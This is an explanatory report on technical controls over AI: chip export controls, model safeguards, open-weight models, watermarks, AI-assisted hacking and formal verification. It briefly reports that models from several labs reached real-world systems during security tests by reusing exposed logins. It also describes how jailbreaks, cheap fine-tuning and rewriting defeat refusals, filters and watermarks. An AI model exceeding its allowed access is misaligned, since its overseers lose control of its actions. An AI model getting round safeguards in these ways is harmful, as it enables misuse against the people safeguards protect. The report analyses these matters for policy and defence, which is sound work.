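A Chinese company can avoid American controls completely by using Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. The protection the controls provide depends on how good those chips are and how many Huawei can make.

At present China can't make nearly enough AI chips of its own. One forecast of the computing power it would acquire in 2026 expected about 60 per cent to come from legally imported Nvidia H200s and only about 25 per cent from Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad would supply the rest. The total was equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. China can probably make plenty of processors, but it seems to be short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips also need, and this limits how many Ascends Huawei can finish. The shortage may ease in 2027 and 2028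 as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT expands its output.

The quality of the chips matters too, especially for training a leading model, which takes thousands of them working closely together for weeks. Tang and Tran say most assessments rate the H200 above Huawei's chips in software, large-scale networking and energy efficiency, though the gap is smaller when engineers tailor a system closely to the Chinese hardware.

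Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that limited access to computing is holding back Chinese labs, and their best models are at least several months behind the American ones. It attributes the shortage to export controls and a lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies would therefore probably have less computing than American ones even without the controls.

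A control built into an Nvidia chip cannot affect a Huawei chip. The United States can only try to slow Huawei's production, for example by restricting its access to the machines and foreign factories it needs.

### Old chips and cheaper training

Every chip sold before a built-in control becomes compulsory can keep working without one. In China, these include smuggled chips and the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally. Petrie thought new firmware could add a licence check to some existing chips, but their owners would have to install it. Tang and Tran note that Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

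The stock of H100s and related chips becomes less important for training as the largest projects grow. Blackwell chips reached customers in large numbers around the start of 2025, so by Petrie and Aarne's estimate the older chips would stay useful for developing the most advanced models until between late 2027 and the end of 2028. They could run models for longer, including open-weight models that others had trained.

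Better training methods make controls on chips less effective, because they let a company do more with the chips it has. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years. A company might already own 10,000 chips, and smuggling that many is much easier than smuggling 80,000. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of America's best ones, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). This can save some of the work of developing the same abilities independently.

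American companies also benefit from better methods, and they have more chips to use them on. Limiting China's supply of chips can therefore preserve an American lead for years, even though Chinese companies keep reaching levels that the Americans passed earlier. This is valuable if the aim is to stay ahead, but the controls only delay Chinese companies from reaching a particular dangerous capability. A lock or location check on new chips has the same limitation.

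### Do controls speed up the supply they are meant to deny?

Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls help Huawei, because Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's and adapt their software to them. On this view, the United States would gain more by keeping China dependent on American technology. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, argues that the United States should tighten controls now while it has a lead to protect. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so each has a commercial interest in its own position.

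The dispute depends partly on whether Huawei is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If it lacks customers, blocking Nvidia gives it a market. If it already sells every good chip it can make, extra demand may raise prices and investment, but won't produce many more chips straight away. The evidence suggests that Huawei is short of capacity. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to produce that year.

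Selling China more chips doesn't seem to have made it give up on self-reliance. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing let some companies import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum share of Chinese ones, and warned others not to buy foreign chips unless they had to. Tang and Tran think the H200 may serve as a temporary bridge while China's own production grows. This weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on foreign suppliers, though controls could still speed up a policy Beijing would have followed anyway.

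Rhodium Group has modelled how much computing the United States and China might each have. In its looser scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers. In its stricter scenario, the United States enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more computing the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

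| US policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and looser ones keep it slow. The American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would still have produced a wider gap in 2027. If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same speed under either policy, strict controls leave a wider gap in 2030 too. The projections therefore favour strict controls for anyone who mainly wants a lead in computing during this decade. But they end in 2030, when a China with a large chip industry would be better placed to catch up, and they don't count the money American companies would lose.

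Controls inside the chips could themselves drive some buyers away. Tang and Tran note that monitoring and conditions on use raise a country's fears of foreign spying and give it a reason to rely on its own computing. An occasional location check is a fairly small burden on an honest buyer, but a licence that another government can refuse to renew is a much larger one, because the buyer has to trust that government for as long as it uses the chip. Many buyers outside China might accept such a licence while no other supplier can provide enough good chips, but fewer would once Huawei could.

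## Do safeguards built into AI models hold?

Controls on chips help determine who can train and run powerful models, but they don't stop people from asking a chatbot dangerous questions. Developers use training, filters and access limits, together called safeguards, to try to stop people from using a model for harm. How well these safeguards hold depends mainly on who has the model. The provider of a hosted model can watch for attacks, fix weaknesses and ban users, but it can't do any of this for copies that people have downloaded.

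### Training, filters and account checks

Refusal training changes the model's own weights. Developers train the model on many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for declining, until it also refuses similar requests that were not in its training data.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that check what the user sends and what the model writes. An output filter can stop an answer partway through, so a user who gets the model to comply may still get nothing useful.

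Account checks apply to the user instead of the text. A provider can ask for proof of identity, keep records and close the account of somebody who repeatedly asks for dangerous things. It can also give verified users, such as professional security testers, more freedom.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The provider can retrain the model if it fails | Comes with the weights, but is cheap to undo |
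| Filters | The provider can update them for everyone at once | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account checks | The provider can refuse or ban users | None |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Comes with the model | Comes with the weights, and is harder to undo |

### How long does a break take?

A way to get past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, the same term used for removing a phone maker's limits. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so once one person finds it, many others can use it.

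A "red team" at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In an early round of tests, four language models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

By late 2025, the best safeguards had become much harder to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

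Developers have put most of this effort into a few kinds of harm. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harms. Times also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards more to effort and investment, such as extra classifiers, than to models becoming more capable. Concentrating on biology makes sense because a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

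More recent results show that strong safeguards still break. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These figures cover different models and harms, so they can't show whether safeguards improved between 2025 and 2026.

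In the formula K/n + c, several hours of expert work is a small K. A criminal without the red team's skills might need far longer, but a well-funded group could hire people with those skills. A provider's main advantage is that it can keep n small. Failed attempts leave records on its servers, and once it finds the method, it can retrain its filters, and the fix applies to every user's next conversation. A jailbreak posted online may stop working within days, whereas the DVD decryption program kept working for years.

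Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

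The practical version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. On a hypothetical service that handles 100 million harmless requests a day, that would mean 380,000 more refusals a day. A provider can nearly always catch more attackers by making its filters stricter, but it will then refuse more harmless requests from students, doctors and security staff.

### Anthropic's pause

A provider can also delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic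 separately decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to allow more time to secure model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The pause is a sign that filters good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next, because the same 4.4 per cent failure rate does more harm when each failure gives an attacker better help. But a company can hold back only its own models. Amodei also wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so unless competitors pause too, people may soon find similar abilities elsewhere, perhaps behind weaker filters.

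### After the download

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This is most true while the developer keeps the model's weights private.

Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold information, and leaves that information in the model. Anyone who has the weights can make the model more likely to answer again with a little more training, called fine-tuning. Businesses often fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, such as to make them better at legal work, so developers can't easily block fine-tuning without making the weights less useful.

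*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) collects evidence on how little effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could be enough, and that existing ways of making models resist tampering were inadequate.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both an open-weight model and a closed one, the latter through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Gomes infers that restricting open weights would not fix the more basic weakness, since many companies let customers fine-tune closed models. That seems to go too far, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples, test the altered model, filter its answers and withdraw it. The company may do these things badly, but a developer can't do them for a model that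 people run on their own computers.

People also share modified models, much as they share unlocked films. By 2025 users had put more than two million public models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them, and a growing proportion of their uploads were altered versions of existing models. Someone who wants a model without refusals may be able to download one that another user has already modified.

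European law has trouble covering these modifications because it uses computation to measure danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Under the Act's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes very little computation, so Gomes thinks it will not qualify.

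### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed material related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. They flagged documents using a list of key terms and, in the more careful versions, used a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

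The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, and about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The paper describes this as more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training.

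This is the most promising result for open-weight models, because the protection stays with the weights. It raises K from a few dozen examples to a large and specialised collection of text, which most people don't have. But once somebody has retrained a model to remove the protection, they can post it for others to download, so the protection holds only if nobody who is able to do this wants to.

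The method has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might look up what it had never learned. The models were also small by current standards, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

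Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, nonetheless tried to reduce a model's hacking ability before releasing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured and deliberately lowered the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3.1 Pro has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the company probably reduced this ability after the model had learned it. If so, *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning could restore it.

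### How much time do closed models buy?

Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once people can download an open model that does the same job. The time open models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long those safeguards can keep a new ability from people who would misuse it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached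 these scores earlier with private models.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry put the gap at six to seven months in an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. No open model had yet matched the 165 that Claude Mythos Preview scored in April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

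In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, but only four to six on public ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, since they could see the questions.

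Most of these estimates fall between three and ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Even a steady lag only delays public access to dangerous abilities. If a closed model becomes able to do something very dangerous in March and open models stay six months behind, anyone can download that ability in September, no matter how much closed models have advanced by then.

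### Can restricting open models backfire?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restrictions on open weights may move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. Most countries can't train leading models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the GPUs that AI needs. For the rest, an open model trained elsewhere is one of the few ways to run AI without sending data abroad. If governments in rich countries restrict such models and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can check what they do.

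The "paradox" is that a restriction meant to make AI safer could make its use harder to see. Gomes points to the smuggling that followed export controls on chips, and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. Gomes would rather release the model weights and put the controls in the hardware, for example through flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), with limits on computing jobs whose purpose can't be verified.

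The evidence shows that people look for substitutes, but it doesn't show that restricting open weights makes the world less safe. The surveyed employees used public tools, many of which run on servers whose providers can filter and log requests. Smuggling made chips harder to track, but also scarcer and more expensive. No working prototype of flexHEG exists, and people can already run small open models on ordinary computers that would never contain it.

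The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a related dispute. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that this is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hospitals can't change tactics as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can do so in a week.

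Gomes's argument is strong for models well behind the frontier, whose abilities are already widely available. Restricting those models would do poorer countries a lot of harm and keep little from criminals. The argument is much weaker for the first open model with some dangerous new ability, because a developer can delay release by six months but can't take the weights back once they are out. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly leaves out open-source models so far, so it is currently largely up to developers whether and when to release them.

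### Marks on AI output

A watermark is a different kind of built-in rule. It lets people generate what they like but marks the result, so that software can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, usually choosing among several that would fit. The watermark tilts those choices:

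1. Before each choice, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely.
3. Later, a detector that has the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

Somebody who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the detector calculates how far g is from that expectation:

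z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

Suppose 140 of 200 tokens are green. Then z is about 5.7, and a person would write such a passage by chance about once in 100 million times. If 35 of 50 tokens are green, the share is the same, but a person would write such a passage by chance about once in 300 times, which is far too often to justify an accusation. Watermarks therefore need fairly long texts. They also need texts with some freedom of wording, since there are few ways to write a famous quotation or a list of capital cities.

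Watermarking text need not make it worse. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs*, tested Google's watermark on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot. Users rated the watermarked answers about as highly as the unmarked ones.

Rewriting weakens the mark. If an editor changes enough of the 200-token passage to make half of its colours random again, about 120 tokens will be green, and an unmarked passage would have at least that many by chance about once in 350 times. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, any watermark can be removed without noticeably lowering the quality of the text.

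The proof assumes someone who makes many small random changes to a text and keeps only those that leave it as good as before. After enough changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same question. A detector has to leave most good answers unflagged, or it would constantly flag human writing, so it will probably miss the altered text too.

The proof assumes that the person can judge quality, that small changes often preserve it, and that a series of such changes can turn any good answer into almost any other. These assumptions are plausible for a short essay, which can be written in many ways, but less plausible for a long technical document in which changing one figure makes others wrong. The proof also doesn't establish how much work the removal takes, and some students may not make the effort.

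Using software that doesn't add a watermark is easier than removing the watermark afterwards. The code that adds it usually sits outside the model's weights, so someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

Marking can still identify the output of people who don't try to hide it, probably a large majority. Gomes credits watermarks with making AI use less anonymous, though they can't prevent misuse. Providers can also use them to keep their own models' output out of future training data. But a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote something, and a mark shouldn't be enough to convict anyone of cheating, because people may be able to forge it.

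A photographer or news organisation can instead attach a signed record of where a picture came from, which is a form of attestation. These records are easy to remove, but honest publishers want to keep them. Such proof works best when the person supplying it benefits from it, as with a chip that proves its location by answering a check quickly.

### Standards without a judge

Learned filters are less rigid than Grimmelmann expected software to be. He thought software could consider only the facts its programmer had thought to include, but a filter that has learned from many examples can apply a standard as vague as "don't help people build weapons" to a request nobody foresaw. It can also recognise a forbidden question when it is reworded or translated, so it is much harder to defeat by avoision than a list of banned words.

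Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-language description of what is allowed and what is not. An AI model turns this into many example conversations, and the classifiers learn from those. To change the standard, the company edits the text and retrains the classifiers. Grimmelmann saw the same plasticity in software, but here the person choosing the rule doesn't have to be a programmer or define every term.

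A learned filter still has much less information to work with than a judge. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words, and the text won't show which of them is asking. An account check can help, for example by confirming that the user works at a hospital. A judge can also ask questions, hear the other side and give reasons that a higher court can examine. A filter produces a score, and two wordings of the same question may get different scores for reasons that even its developers can't state.

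Developers also publish the principles they want their main models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. This partly answers Lessig's worry that software governs people without their noticing, because anyone can read the principles and object to them. But training only makes a model's behaviour resemble the principles, and the model doesn't carry them out line by line as instructions. People have to test the model to find out how closely it follows them.

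Learned safeguards can fail suddenly, and there may be no single faulty line of code for the developer to correct. Retraining a filter against one attack doesn't prove that a similar attack will fail. On a hosted service, the provider can send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and users can appeal if the provider allows it. With a downloaded model, the user is the only person available to review a decision.

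## Does more capable AI favour those who break technical rules or those who build them?

Breaking a well-designed digital lock used to take expertise that few people had. AI now makes some of that expertise easier to get, both for people who want to break technical rules and for people who build them.

In the formula K/n + c, AI mainly lowers K, the cost of finding a break. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to break a lock and an AI model can do it for $200 (both figures are invented). Most people would wait for somebody else to publish a method at the old price, but many can afford to find their own at the new one, so designers gain less from keeping attackers apart. Replacing the lock every three months also becomes a weaker defence, because the yearly cost of breaking each new lock falls from $80,000 to $800. But designers can also spend $200 to have the model attack the lock before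 they sell it, and fix whatever it finds.

### A hardened network for $168

The clearest evidence of how cheap an attack can be comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. In some earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

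OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts at the UK's hardest cyber test, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In April, the first model to finish a much easier range succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

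Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching for intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The result therefore doesn't show that a criminal with an ordinary subscription could break into a well-defended company. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because if the model's true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

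Many real systems still withstand attacks by AI. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. The model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and left 140 unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Criminals are already using weaker models. In September, experts had not seen attacks rise to match the record number of security fixes, but by late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, and exploited only familiar weaknesses. A control that has survived because few people bothered to attack it is therefore already losing some of its protection.

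### Long keys and short ones

Many technical controls depend on digital signatures, and RSA is widely used to make them. An RSA public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who works out the primes can forge the owner's signature, so a chip that relied on that key to check its licences would accept forged ones.

Researchers test the strength of RSA by factoring published challenge numbers. In February 2020, six researchers set a record by factoring an 829-bit number. The record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI agents, and then Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

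*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, attributes them to "faster engineering, not a math break". Lu and Weis used existing software adapted to run on GPUs. The 896-bit number took about 30 GPU-years, and the site estimates that a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much. That is about 900 GPU-years, or 33 days on 10,000 GPUs. By the same method, a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about a trillion GPU-years.

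AI thus reduced the need for specialist engineers but didn't make the mathematical problem any easier. A product that relies on a 1,024-bit key is now vulnerable to anyone with a large data centre, and the owners of AI chips are the people who have them. Longer keys are still far beyond their reach, unless someone discovers a much faster way to factor large numbers.

### Code that nobody was meant to read

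Companies usually sell programs as machine code, which computers can run but people find very hard to read. Decompilation rebuilds readable source code from machine code. For popular video games, this used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reports that by October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI, and that decomp.dev, one of their main websites, had announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original.

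AISI found something similar when it tested reverse engineering, or working out how a finished product functions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a tool to decode an unfamiliar program in under 11 minutes, for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Customers with a copy of a program have always been able to study it, as the DVD case showed in 1999. The tedium of tracing thousands of steps protected many programs, but AI agents can do that work with little human effort. This weakens any control that relies on nobody understanding how it works, but does little harm to one whose designers publish the code and keep only the signing key secret. Games are an easy case, though, because the whole program is in a file that an agent can read. A chip's circuits are not in such a file, and its maker can also encrypt the firmware.

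### Proving that a program obeys a rule

In September, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, described another advantage for attackers. They can see whether an attack has worked, so an automated tool can be set to stop when one succeeds, while defenders usually have no clear sign that they have succeeded. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way".

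Formal verification gives the builders of software a clear sign of success. It produces a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property. Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs and hopes that the rest behave alike. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10^38 possible inputs, far too many to try, but a proof can cover all of them. The work has four steps:

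1. Somebody states the property precisely, for example that the program never reads memory outside its own area. This statement is the specification.
2. They describe in mathematical terms what each instruction in the program does.
3. A person or an AI model writes a proof that the property follows.
4. A separate program, the proof checker, tests every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

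Because of the last step, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again.

Until recently the third step took too much work for almost everybody. It took 20 person-years to prove that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, was correct. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

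The comparison with seL4 overstates the gain, because the seL4 proof covered nearly everything the kernel was supposed to do, while the new proofs cover narrower properties. For example, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, attackers often break into software through memory errors, and hardly anyone would have paid experts to rule out such errors in 123 libraries.

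A licence check on a chip looks well suited to this method. The rule is short, requiring only that the chip do no calculations without a valid, unused licence, and the firmware that applies it could be small. A proof could rule out the kind of software mistake that would let one person unlock every chip with a single program.

### What a proof leaves out

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that does verification, argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is very optimistic about the technique but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

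The driver that Nvidia released by accident illustrates the problem. Even if someone had proved that the company's gaming cards accepted only drivers with its signature, the cards would still have accepted this one, because Nvidia had signed it.

A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described, so it doesn't stop an owner who alters the circuits. It can't detect false information either, so a front company that gets a real licence under a false name satisfies the specification. A proof about an American chip has no effect on a buyer who switches to a Huawei one.

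The safeguards inside AI models benefit least. Nobody has a definition of "don't help people build weapons" precise enough for a proof checker to use, and the rule is spread across billions of learned numbers. Developers can prove things about the ordinary software around a model, such as that every answer passes through a filter before the user sees it, but they can't prove that the filter will judge the answer correctly.

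### Hours to patch, years to replace

Builders can also use AI to look for flaws in systems that are already running. In two weeks, AISI engineers using AI models found and fixed several real problems in a test version of the institute's own cloud platform, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours (summarised in KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

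Defenders can't move quite as fast as attackers, because a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person still has to weigh each risky change.

Chips are far slower to change. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the whole changeover would take roughly four to eight years. In about seven months, AI models went from sometimes beating AISI's weakly defended network to always beating a hardened one. A designer who starts on a chip today has to guess what attackers will be able to do after perhaps ten more advances of that size.

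Firmware updates are less effective for restricted chips than for ordinary software, because the chip's owner may prefer to keep the flaw and can use a published fix to find it. If the flaw is in the circuits, or in a key that the maker has fixed permanently in the chip, there may be no update to install. The American standards agency NIST plans to disallow RSA in the systems it governs after 2035, mainly because of quantum computers, and a chip that can recognise only RSA signatures cannot switch to another kind.

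### When nobody fears the penalty

An AI system may itself be the party that gets round a rule. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Punishment deters people because they expect to lose money or freedom. An AI system has neither, so in Wu's model the expected penalty pS is zero however likely detection is. The law can still punish the people who built or ran the system, which gives them a reason to restrain it, but only if they foresee what it might do. Beyond that, enforcing the rule depends on stopping the act itself.

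### Which controls gain and which lose

More capable AI most weakens controls that depended on secret code, complexity or a shortage of skilled attackers. The evidence for software is good and includes a controlled test, the rebuilt games and the attacks the NCSC has seen. The evidence for AI chips is indirect, since none of these cases involved an owner trying to unlock one. It still seems reasonable to expect that a firmware lock designed in 2024 would now be easier to break than its designers assumed.

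Hosted services are in a better position because their operators can patch within hours and decide who gets the best tools. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for the public and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. This gives defenders a head start only until open models catch up.

Small, precise checks could benefit too, if their makers use the new proof methods before selling the product. The 123 libraries are encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that a verified licence check can withstand a determined owner's attempts to break it. These methods also suit simple licensing better than flexHEG, whose rules about what a chip is computing are much harder to specify.

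More capable AI has hardly weakened some protections. It can't make a distant chip answer a location check in time, because signals can't travel faster than light. Software expertise from AI is also little help with the delicate physical work of opening thousands of chips. A smuggler might need fewer specialists to plan the attack, which would make it easier to hide, but would still need skilled technicians and spare chips. Designers who want a lock to last for years therefore have more reason than before to ensure that it can only be broken by physical tampering, and to keep the software around it small enough to prove correct.

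## Who controls the control, and who pays for it?

The harder a technical control is for a device's owner to bypass, the more power it gives to whoever holds its keys. In 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip whose keys it would hold, and people still cite what happened to it in debates about AI chips.

### A telephone with a spare key

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, then the standard American cipher. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a new chip from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), an FBI briefing for the White House, put the price of 9,000 of the new devices at about $9 million and suggested paying for them from a Justice Department fund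 of forfeited assets.

The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. It relied on "key escrow", which means that somebody other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new session key, which scrambled the conversation.
2. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own permanent key, and sent this copy and its serial number at the start of the call.
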